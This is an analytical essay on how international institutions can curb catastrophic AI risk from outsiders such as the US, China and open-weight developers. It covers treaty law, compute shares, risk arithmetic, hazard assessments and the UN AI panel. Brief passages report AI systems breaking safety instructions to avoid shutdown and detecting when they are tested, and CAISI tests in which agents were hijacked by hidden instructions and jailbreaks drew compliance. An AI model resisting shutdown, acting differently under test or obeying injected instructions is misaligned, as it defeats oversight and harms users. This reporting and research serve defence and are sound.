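# What international institutions can do to reduce catastrophic AI risk from actors outside their membership

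## Who is outside, and why a few outsiders can carry most of the risk

International institutions reduce the dangers of a technology mainly by setting rules for the states that join them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, can inspect civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons because governments signed agreements that let its inspectors in. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse, an accident, or a system acting against its instructions. Harm on that scale would cross borders, so a government that has accepted strict rules for its own AI companies still has to worry about companies and governments that have accepted none, as does the institution that wrote the rules.

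### Four kinds of outsider

The word "institution" can cover several kinds of arrangement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles of conduct. An organisation with a headquarters and staff fits that definition, but so does a treaty alone or a series of summits that each end in a declaration.

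A member is a state that belongs to an organisation. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which that treaty is in force. A state can belong to an organisation without being a party to a treaty the organisation helps enforce. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, are members of the IAEA but not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement behind most of the agency's inspections. "Outsider" is the broadest of the three terms and means any actor, state or otherwise, that an institution's rules do not bind.

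An actor is an outsider only in relation to a particular rule, and it may still behave carefully. Parties to a rule may also cheat. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. That was a failure of compliance, which is a different problem from outsiders, though some of the same tools help with both.

Outsiders differ in how much influence an institution still has over them. A state that never joined, like India with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no obligations under the treaty and has never had to declare its facilities to the treaty's inspectors, so the institution starts out knowing relatively little. North Korea joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal in January 2003, a few weeks after expelling the IAEA's inspectors. By then the agency had years of records on the reactor at Yongbyon, but North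 Korea had also seen for years how inspectors work.

Another kind of outsider is a member that rejects one instrument but keeps its seat, its vote and its share of the budget. It can obstruct from within, but other governments can also still argue with it there. This case matters most for AI because it describes the United States at the United Nations.

The remaining outsiders are companies and private groups, which cannot join an ordinary treaty between states. A treaty applies to a company only if a state turns it into domestic law, so a company based in a country outside the treaty has to follow only its own government's rules. A clandestine group may operate inside a member state and ignore the law there, as the Aum Shinrikyo sect did in Japan before it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

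### Why an institution cannot just extend its rules

International law does not allow states to write a treaty that binds everybody regardless of consent. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, in the text printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a state that is not a party) unless that state consents. Article 35 is stricter about obligations, which bind a third state only if the parties intended them to and that state expressly accepts them in writing. Neither silence nor taking part in the negotiations counts as acceptance.

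Lawyers state this rule as a Latin maxim, *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* (agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties). The scholarly commentary *Article 34* bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states, and treats it as the counterpart of the principle that parties must keep their agreements. If consent makes a promise binding, a state that has not consented has no promise to keep. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept much of its content as customary law, and no large power disputes this particular rule.

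According to the commentary, the rule is not absolute. Custom and other sources of law can bind a state without its signature, as the headings of Articles 38 and 43 in the British edition from the FCDO (1980) indicate. But those are exceptions, so an institution that wants to change what an outsider does must usually influence the outsider's information, reputation, interests or surroundings rather than its legal duties.

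Persuading a foreign government may not be enough to change what an AI laboratory under its authority does, and a laboratory may sometimes change course when its government will not. Natorski finds that states still make the decisive choices in AI diplomacy, however many firms and campaign groups attend the meetings. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, emphasizes instead that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Both can be right, since states have the power to coerce, while firms make the technical decisions.

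### Where the capability is

Most of the world is outside most AI agreements. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven wealthy industrial democracies of the G7 took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states took part in none. This is deeply unfair, but it gives a misleading picture of catastrophic risk, because hardly any of the hundred could train a frontier model (a model at or near the highest general capability yet reached), and the United States, which can, took part in all seven.

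Compute, meaning the hardware and operations that go into training and running AI models, is a better guide. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists serving in a personal capacity, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The panel's count of notable models from the same year is less lopsided, with 59 from US institutions, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms accounted for 91% of all these models.

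These figures leave out any cluster that a government has hidden, and they count notable models, which need not be frontier models. They also sort clusters by location rather than ownership, although location is arguably what matters for law, since a government can send an inspector to a building on its own soil. Even so, the rough picture is hard to dispute. A treaty that every country except the United States and China joined would cover about a tenth of the compute in those clusters. It would cover a quarter if China also joined, and 85% if the United States joined but China did not.

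Open-weight models spread AI capability beyond the companies that first developed it, so there are more people to persuade than if it had stayed concentrated there. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, the gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 149.7 of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from November 2025.

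Open-weight models probably lag the leading models by more than four months, and something over half a year seems a fair estimate. Epoch's four-month figure comes from a generous test. For each day between 1 January and 28 May, Epoch took the top open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5% of statistical resamples of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable systems. *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyber capabilities, the October 2026 entry in Epoch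 AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months.

That is still not long, and developers cannot take back an open-weight model once they publish it. They also cannot see what people do with it, so the United Nations panel rates their ability to limit misuse as "almost none". It rates closed developers' ability as the best available but "currently insufficient". Late in October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker could do the same even in a country with excellent AI laws.

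Outsiders include a very small group at the frontier and a large, scattered group some months behind. A rule that binds only frontier laboratories delays the second group by roughly the length of that lag, unless it also binds whoever publishes the weights. It is unclear how much this delay helps. Defenders can use the time to repair software with the newer models, which may be enough for some dangers. For others, such as help with making a pathogen, a capability is about as dangerous if it arrives half a year later.

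### The position of the United States

On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States, which has three quarters of the compute, "totally rejects" any attempt to build what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the country would watch the technology closely through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked the assembly that day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, and for the leading countries to share what they learn about new dangers. Shortly before, the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that neither the United States nor China signed the call.

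Trump repeated the position to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen on 19 November, and went slightly further. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Abstaining would leave other governments free to adopt such rules, but if he meant the second remark literally, the United States intends to prevent them and may put pressure on governments that would otherwise have joined.

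The United States still signs some technology agreements and holds talks on AI. In the same speech, Trump said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days earlier his government and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. In September, American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns. Washington therefore stays outside general rules but joins arrangements that it selects. A position taken in a speech is also easy to reverse. A later president, or Trump himself after a bad enough accident, could take another view, and an institution that had stayed in contact with Washington would be better placed to act on the change.

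China's position is less clear. President Xi Jinping urged international cooperation on AI in July 2026, but his government did not sign the September appeal either. An institution planning for outsiders should probably treat both powers as outsiders to any binding rule they have not consented to in writing.

### How much of the risk a few outsiders can carry

A simple piece of probability shows why the number of members can mislead. Suppose that *n* projects around the world are each developing frontier AI, and write *p_i* for the chance that project *i* causes a catastrophe in some fixed period. If the projects are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does is the product of all the terms (1 − *p_i*). The chance that at least one does is therefore

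P = 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*).

Nobody knows the true values of *p_i*. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said in a United Nations release (2026) that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. We can conclude little more from this than that the values are not zero, so the numbers here are illustrative. If ten projects each carry a 1% risk, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If eight of them then come under an institution whose rules cut each one's risk by nine tenths, to 0.1%, while the other two stay at 1%, the combined risk falls to 2.8%.

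That is a large gain, but the two outsiders account for 2.0%, which is now about 70% of the remaining risk. Making the eight members perfectly safe would only reduce the total from 2.8% to 2.0%, while halving the risk from the two outsiders would reduce it to about 1.8%.

| Case | Inside the rules | Outside the rules | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | none | 10 at 1% | 9.6% |
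| Eight projects join | 8 at 0.1% | 2 at 1% | 2.8% |
| Members become perfectly safe | 8 at 0% | 2 at 1% | 2.0% |
| Outsiders halve their risk | 8 at 0.1% | 2 at 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Three members' projects move outside | 5 at 0.1% | 5 at 1% | 5.4% |
| Outsiders cut corners | 8 at 0.1% | 2 at 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Only two projects join | 2 at 0.1% | 8 at 1% | 7.9% |

The lower rows are the worrying ones. If members slow down, an outsider may see a chance to take the lead and drop its own precautions. Once each outsider's risk passes about 4.5%, total risk is back above 9.6% and the whole gain from the rules is lost. Members' restraint can also push projects outside the membership, since companies, as Chesterman notes, tend to look for permissive jurisdictions. In the last row, excellent rules cover only two projects out of ten and reduce total risk from 9.6% to 7.9%. This split is uncomfortably close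 to the real distribution of AI development, with most of the frontier outside any binding international rule.

Restraint by members could also lower the risk from outsiders. If outsiders were hurrying only because members were, they would slow down when members did. Members who publish their safety methods also give outsiders an easy way to lower their own risk. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether restraint would raise or lower outsiders' risk overall, but in this example that risk would have to rise a bit more than fourfold before the rules backfired.

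These calculations assume that projects fail independently, which is false in several important ways. Laboratories copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so every project might share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, all failures have one common cause, and whenever one project fails, every project at least as risky fails too. The combined risk is then the largest single *p_i*. For ten projects at 1%, that is 1%, rather than the 9.6% that independence would give. If the eight members cut their risk to 0.1%, the combined risk stays at 1%, because the outsiders' risk has not changed. The truth presumably lies between independence and this extreme.

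The independence assumption also leaves out theft and publication. If an outsider steals a member's model, or downloads one the member has published, the outsider's *p_i* depends on what the member did. The assumption leaves out defence too, since one laboratory's system might catch or blunt an attack by another's. The formula also covers only a single period. If the figures are annual and nothing changes, 2.8% a year compounds to roughly 24% over a decade, and 9.6% a year to roughly 63%.

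### Total effort and the weakest participant

How much non-participation matters depends on the kind of good an institution is trying to supply. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), building on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes global goods that depend on total effort from those that depend on the weakest participant. Cutting greenhouse gases is the standard example of the first kind. A tonne less carbon dioxide helps equally wherever it comes from, so a country that refuses to take part does damage in proportion to its emissions, and everyone else's cuts still count. Eradicating smallpox is an example of the second kind. The disease could return to any country as long as it circulated in one, so the campaign succeeded only when transmission stopped in the last country that had it, Somalia, in 1977.

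The formula suggests that AI safety is only partly a weakest-link problem, though people often describe it as one. When every *p_i* is small, the combined risk is close to their sum, so safety depends on total effort, and cutting any project's risk by one percentage point helps about equally. The weakest link matters most when one actor is much more dangerous than the rest. If one outsider has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and nine members have a 1% chance each, the total risk is about 54%. If all nine members cut their risk by nine tenths, the total is still about 50%. An institution deciding whether to spend its next million on its own members or on a particular outsider therefore has to estimate how reckless that outsider is, and such estimates are poor.

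Barrett's weakest-link cases show that strong countries can benefit from financing weak ones. Rich countries had reason to fund vaccination in poor ones because it protected them too. This applies only partly to AI. A country that could not eliminate smallpox usually lacked money or clinics, but the "weakest" participant in AI is the one with the least restraint. That may well be the richest and most capable actor of all, whom nobody can pay to be careful. Money and technical help look more promising for a small state that might otherwise become a haven for companies leaving countries with stricter rules.

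An institution can try to lower the risk from an outsider through eight broad kinds of measures, which run roughly from least to most intrusive. One exception is arranging for warnings, which intrudes less than restricting trade but is mainly useful later, when something has already gone wrong.

1. Publish hazard assessments that the outsider's own officials and engineers will use.
2. Host debate that an outsider can attend without signing anything.
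3. Confer standing or withhold it, so that others treat the outsider differently.
4. Watch programmes whose owners have not agreed to it.
5. Reward states that enter, and restrict trade with those that stay out.
6. Reach foreign companies and private groups through their customers and suppliers.
7. Arrange warning and help for the day an outsider's system causes harm.
8. Oblige an outsider that refuses, or stop it.

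## Publishing hazard assessments that outsiders will use

A hazard assessment is a published judgement of what an AI system or line of research could do and how likely it is to cause harm. It is not binding, so an institution needs nobody's consent to write one, and a government that rejects all of the institution's rules can still read it. This makes assessment the easiest of the eight measures to start. Assessments are also very easy to ignore, so an institution has to write them for readers who did not request them.

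### How a document can change what an outsider does

The most direct way for an institution to reduce the risk from outsiders is to help them estimate the danger accurately. A catastrophe would probably kill their own people too, so a government or laboratory that presses ahead presumably thinks its project is safe enough. It may be wrong, and good evidence could change its mind.

A published hazard assessment also reaches people the outsider depends on. An insurer who learns that developers cannot reliably control their systems may raise premiums or refuse cover, wherever the developer is based. Suppliers may ask harder questions, engineers may refuse certain work, and voters may press a government that has ignored foreign critics.

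A public warning also makes it harder for governments to claim ignorance. When the UN's scientific panel on AI released its first report, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Such a warning could have some legal weight. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A government that has received a detailed warning will find it harder to plead ignorance, although a general warning about AI falls far short of giving it knowledge of a particular act.

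How much a warning should change an outsider's estimate of a risk depends on what the outsider believes about its source. Suppose a foreign laboratory thinks its project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the laboratory should multiply those odds by the chance it would receive such a warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance it would receive the same warning if the danger weren't. The figures below are invented.

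| How the laboratory sees the institution | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about nearly everything | 90% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Usually right | 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Warns only when all its experts agree | 40% | 2% | 16.8% | 0.6% |

If stopping would cost the laboratory 1 unit of profit and a catastrophe would cost it 50, it should stop once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 2%. A warning from the institution that warns about nearly everything leaves its estimate below 2%, while a warning from either of the others raises it above. But if bankruptcy capped the laboratory's losses at, say, 5 units, it would carry on until its estimate reached 20%, and none of the three warnings would stop it. An assessment can correct a mistake about danger, but it does little to deter an outsider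 that understands the danger and expects others to suffer most of the harm.

### What makes an assessment influential

Environmental policy researchers have studied for decades what leads people to use an assessment. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson argue that an assessment is influential when its readers find it salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face, credible if they believe the science, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of people like them.

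These are judgements by a particular audience, so the same report can be credible in London but not in Delhi. Frank Biermann's study of India, in the same book, found that Indian experts distrusted early climate assessments in which few Indians had taken part. Their distrust had some basis. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated methane emissions from Indian rice fields at about 38 million tonnes a year, largely by extrapolating from measurements elsewhere. Indian scientists then measured the fields and arrived at about 4 million. Their involvement made the estimate much more accurate as well as more acceptable in India.

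The three qualities can conflict. A process that includes more countries may gain legitimacy but take so long that its findings come too late to inform any decision. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no single body can be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. It recommends a slow UN report that governments help to write and a quick annual report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI.

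### Mandate and authors

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years. They write an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need.

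Two limits in this mandate matter a lot for catastrophic risk. The United Nations panel synthesises existing research and has no mandate to run its own tests. It also has to leave out military AI, which it reads as excluding chemical and biological misuse wherever that concerns the military domain. This exclusion probably helped the resolution pass smoothly, but it prevents the panel from assessing secret weapons programmes, which are about the most worrying outsiders.

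The scope is otherwise very wide, from farming to children's safety. Pouget and colleagues had anticipated that a report only about extreme risks would frustrate countries that mostly worry about missing out on AI, while a broad one would take longer and might dilute the discussion of risk. A narrow mandate would suit an institution that wants to influence a few frontier developers, though the General Assembly might never have approved one.

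Governments influenced the panel mainly by choosing its members. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American representative, who had requested the recorded vote, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

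Two of the 40 members are nonetheless from the United States, as many as from China. An institution should recruit scientists from countries outside its membership even when it cannot recruit their governments. American engineers are more likely to trust an assessment that American computer scientists helped to write, whatever their government thinks of the body that published it.

Recruiting from everywhere can also raise doubts about the panel's independence. Ukraine's representative said it abstained because the Russian nominee had close links to Russian state institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. Members have to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argued that the panel should publish itemised declarations for each member, as the European Medicines Agency does. Some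 of the panel's money also comes from a private fund rooted in technology wealth. Outsiders who want to dismiss the findings could cite either the members' ties or this funding.

### Should governments own the text?

Governments chose the UN AI panel's authors and then did not intervene in their work. They intended even UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The best-known alternative is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues preferred a similar model for the UN, warning that a purely scientist-led process might weaken its statements about risk and still fail to win governments' support.

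There is a strong case for giving governments ownership of assessments that outsiders will use, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to call it propaganda a year later. But IPCC reports usually take five to seven years, and critics accuse the process of trading accuracy for compromise. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the AI panel, defended separating science from politics on similar grounds at the launch, in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. He said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example.

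In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise. Independent experts would draft the report, and an elected council of 40 states would then approve it, if necessary by a two-thirds majority. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' words would also require a two-thirds majority. This would have let the United States formally disagree without giving it a veto. It would not have helped much if the United States had refused to sit on the council, which seems likely given how it voted. When a government objects to the body's existence, independence from state approval is probably the better choice, since it at least keeps the text honest for everyone else.

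### Evidence and agreement

An assessment can only be as good as the evidence its writers can get. The United Nations panel acknowledges that companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Morse and colleagues suggested a standing industry council, reasoning that firms would share more if they met the experts regularly. Firms would also gain a chance to shape the findings. Waiting for indisputable evidence is not a solution either. Bengio noted at the launch that studies of AI and jobs typically take one or two years, by which time the systems have changed.

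The resolution does not set a rule for how the panel should settle disagreements. When the Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on one and publish it. The preliminary report appeared in July 2026 and, according to its disclaimer, represents a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, described a stricter standard, calling the report the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. These accounts differ slightly, but under either one, a contested claim needed unusually wide support to be included.

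For catastrophic risk, this way of writing loses a lot of information. Suppose 30 of 40 experts put some danger at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. The average is 5.75%, and the disagreement is also useful information. But all 40 could agree only that the danger "cannot be ruled out", which would be equally true at one in a million. The last row of the table suggests that agreement makes the remaining warnings more persuasive, but readers should not assume a danger is small because an assessment doesn't mention it.

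The panel's findings on catastrophe show both effects. It concludes that the gap between fast-growing capabilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and it is striking that scientists from 37 countries agreed on this. It describes novices using AI for attacks, and autonomous systems that nobody can reliably control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. But the panel gives no probability of catastrophe. It says that AI is steadily lowering the expertise private groups need for a biological attack, but that the size of the risk remains poorly understood.

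The passages on computer security would be more useful to an outsider. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Ministries in countries that reject the UN's role in AI run much the same software, and their officials can act on findings like these without accepting the rest of the report.

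### Publication and updating

Language and timing both affect how useful a published assessment is to outsiders. The page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. An engineer in Shenzhen who reads only Chinese can see the conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The panel also had to publish in time for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the meeting of states that receives its report.

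That deadline left about six weeks for writing. The report used figures up to May and came out on 1 July, which is unusually fast for a UN document. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue of May 2027. According to the panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the length is multiplied by between 3.3 and 8 each year, and over a five-year IPCC cycle even the slower rate would multiply it by about 380.

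Stale findings are dangerous because they can falsely reassure people. An official who reads that AI cannot yet do something may be relying on tests of a model two generations old. Every statement about what a system cannot do should therefore include the model's name and the test date. Thematic briefs can help between annual reports if the panel issues them when something changes rather than when a meeting is due. Morse and colleagues instead suggested that working groups update their findings every six months.

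### The International AI Safety Report

The International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety preceded the UN panel, is faster and narrower, and fits the second of the two reports that Pouget and colleagues wanted. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. It covers only general-purpose AI. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair has the final say when the advisers cannot agree. Advisers can record their dissent, as Ireland's representative did on the 2024 interim report, objecting that its tone was too negative.

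More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers. China and the United Kingdom backed the report. The United States had backed the first full edition in 2025 but declined to back this one, TIME reported. Governments that back such a report support the process but do not commit themselves to the findings.

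The International AI Safety Report was more specific than the UN panel about biological weapons. It reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon. It also concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The conclusion about loss of control needs frequent checking, and the team has published shorter updates between annual editions.

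The two reports overlap too much for an outsider to count them as independent warnings. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the international report for several of its central points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait and risk acting too late. The overlap is unsurprising, since both summarise the same research. A sceptic in Washington or Beijing would learn more from a separate test that reached the same conclusion.

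### Testing an outsider's model without permission

Such tests are possible for open-weight models because a government institute can download a foreign developer's model and examine it without asking the developer or its government. The institute can also use tools, mentioned by the UN panel, that try to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity. Outside testers can use these tools on closed models only if the company gives them deeper access.

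The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an assessment of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

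CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents handled. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American comparison models.

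For catastrophic risk, the capability results matter more than the 94% figure. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so even a perfect refusal rate would stop only attackers who didn't bother to do so. Hijacking, by contrast, harms the developer's own customers, so DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix it, whatever it thinks of the US government.

CAISI's findings are easy to check, because other laboratories can download the same models, but they came from a government that is China's rival. CAISI tested the models for Chinese Communist Party narratives in the same study, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the Commerce Department would have issued some warning whatever the tests showed (the first row of the table). An international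 institution could do better by having institutes in several countries run identical tests on American and Chinese models and publish the methods.

This kind of testing still happens after release, when nobody can recall the weights. It also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a determined attacker may find better prompts or tools than the testers did. The models in CAISI's study are now more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

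### Mirror life

The clearest recent case of a warning that changed conduct comes from biology. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same version of each. "Mirror life" would be built from the reversed versions. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. Viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably not infect the mirror version either, so mirror bacteria might spread without natural limits.

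The authors published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

Adamala, who works at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell herself and gave it up after studying the risks. That sacrifice made the warning much more credible than it would have been from a career critic of biotechnology. The 38 authors, who also included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, had no authority over other laboratories.

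Scientists discussed the warning in 2025, at a February meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and later at conferences in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Researchers continued to argue about which work to restrict. Some groups, such as Ting Zhu's at Westlake University in China, make mirror-image proteins, which may have medical uses. The *Science* paper did not call for this work to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, is a harder case because it would be a large step towards a mirror cell.

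AI institutions should be careful about how much they take from the mirror-cell assessment. Few people could build a mirror cell, no company earned money from one, and chemists could make the useful molecules without it. Frontier AI has enormous revenues and rival governments behind it. AI institutions can still use the assessment's method, which was to ask the people doing the dangerous work to help assess it, name the step to prevent, and leave most of the neighbouring research alone.

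### When a warning advertises a weapon

Publishing a hazard can also give someone the idea of exploiting it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons, which the journalist Alan Cullison later recovered from a computer in Kabul. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them," al-Zawahiri wrote, adding that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern about how simply they could be made. Al-Qaeda later recruited scientists and set up an anthrax laboratory in Afghanistan, though it apparently never obtained a strain suitable for an attack.

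From the warnings he had in mind, he learned that the weapons were terrible and easy to make. Defenders often need to know how dangerous a weapon is, but they can seldom do much with the knowledge that it is easy to make. Assessors can report that a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon without naming the pathogen, the prompt or the step where the help mattered, and can give those details privately to the developer and to health authorities. Software flaws are easier to handle because testers can wait to publish until the maker has repaired them.

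Outsiders will discount a warning whose evidence they cannot see, and if dangerous findings can be withheld, a developer might suppress an embarrassing one by calling it dangerous. The institution could let a few scientists from outsider countries inspect the sensitive material under agreed conditions and then say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. Before publishing anything more, the institution should ask whether defenders or attackers would gain more from it, and how quickly each could act.

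### Signs that an assessment had an effect

If an outsider changes its plans or acts against its short-term interest soon after an assessment appears, that is better evidence of the assessment's influence than downloads, headlines or speeches, which show only that people noticed it. Adamala's decision comes close. She abandoned a research programme and gave the risk analysis as her reason, but she was one of the assessors rather than a reader.

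After a hazard assessment is published, an AI laboratory might delay a release, keep a model's weights private after publishing earlier ones, or adopt a test that the assessors recommended. An insurer might copy the assessment's wording into an exclusion. Each of these actions could have another explanation. For instance, a company may withhold weights so that it can charge for access, but describe the decision as a safety measure. The institution will have stronger evidence of its influence if it writes down beforehand which outsider it hopes to influence, what that outsider currently plans, and what change would count as success. Later interviews and internal documents can then help show whether the assessment affected the outsider's decision.

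Repeated testing gives the clearest evidence of whether publication helps. If assessors publish a weakness in an open-weight model, they can run the same test on the developer's next release and on comparable models whose weaknesses they did not publicise. A larger improvement in the developer's model would suggest that publication helped. The assessors would need to keep some questions private, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass the test without fixing the weakness.

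## Hosting debate with those who will not join

A government can read a hazard assessment and keep its reaction private, but if it sends someone to a meeting, other governments can ask what it thinks and what might change its mind. A forum here means any meeting, or series of meetings, that outsiders can attend without accepting rules. Attending commits nobody to anything, which makes forums almost as easy to start as assessments but also leads critics to dismiss them.

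### What a forum can do that a rulebook cannot

People who negotiate binding rules have good reason to hide their fears, because the other side can demand concessions in return for easing them. Admitting a fear is less risky when there is nothing to sign. Two governments might each be racing to build stronger AI because each believes the other will never slow down. If they are wrong, they are unlikely to find out without talking.

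Governments also need to agree on definitions before they can promise much. If one government counts an AI incident only when somebody dies, and another counts every escape from a test environment, nobody can compare their reports. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

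Forums also introduce people to one another. The Xinhua report *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) describes a joint event that Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation, held during the UN's AI meeting in Geneva in July 2026. An official who hears an alarming rumour about a Chinese laboratory has a better chance of checking it if she already knows someone in Beijing to ring.

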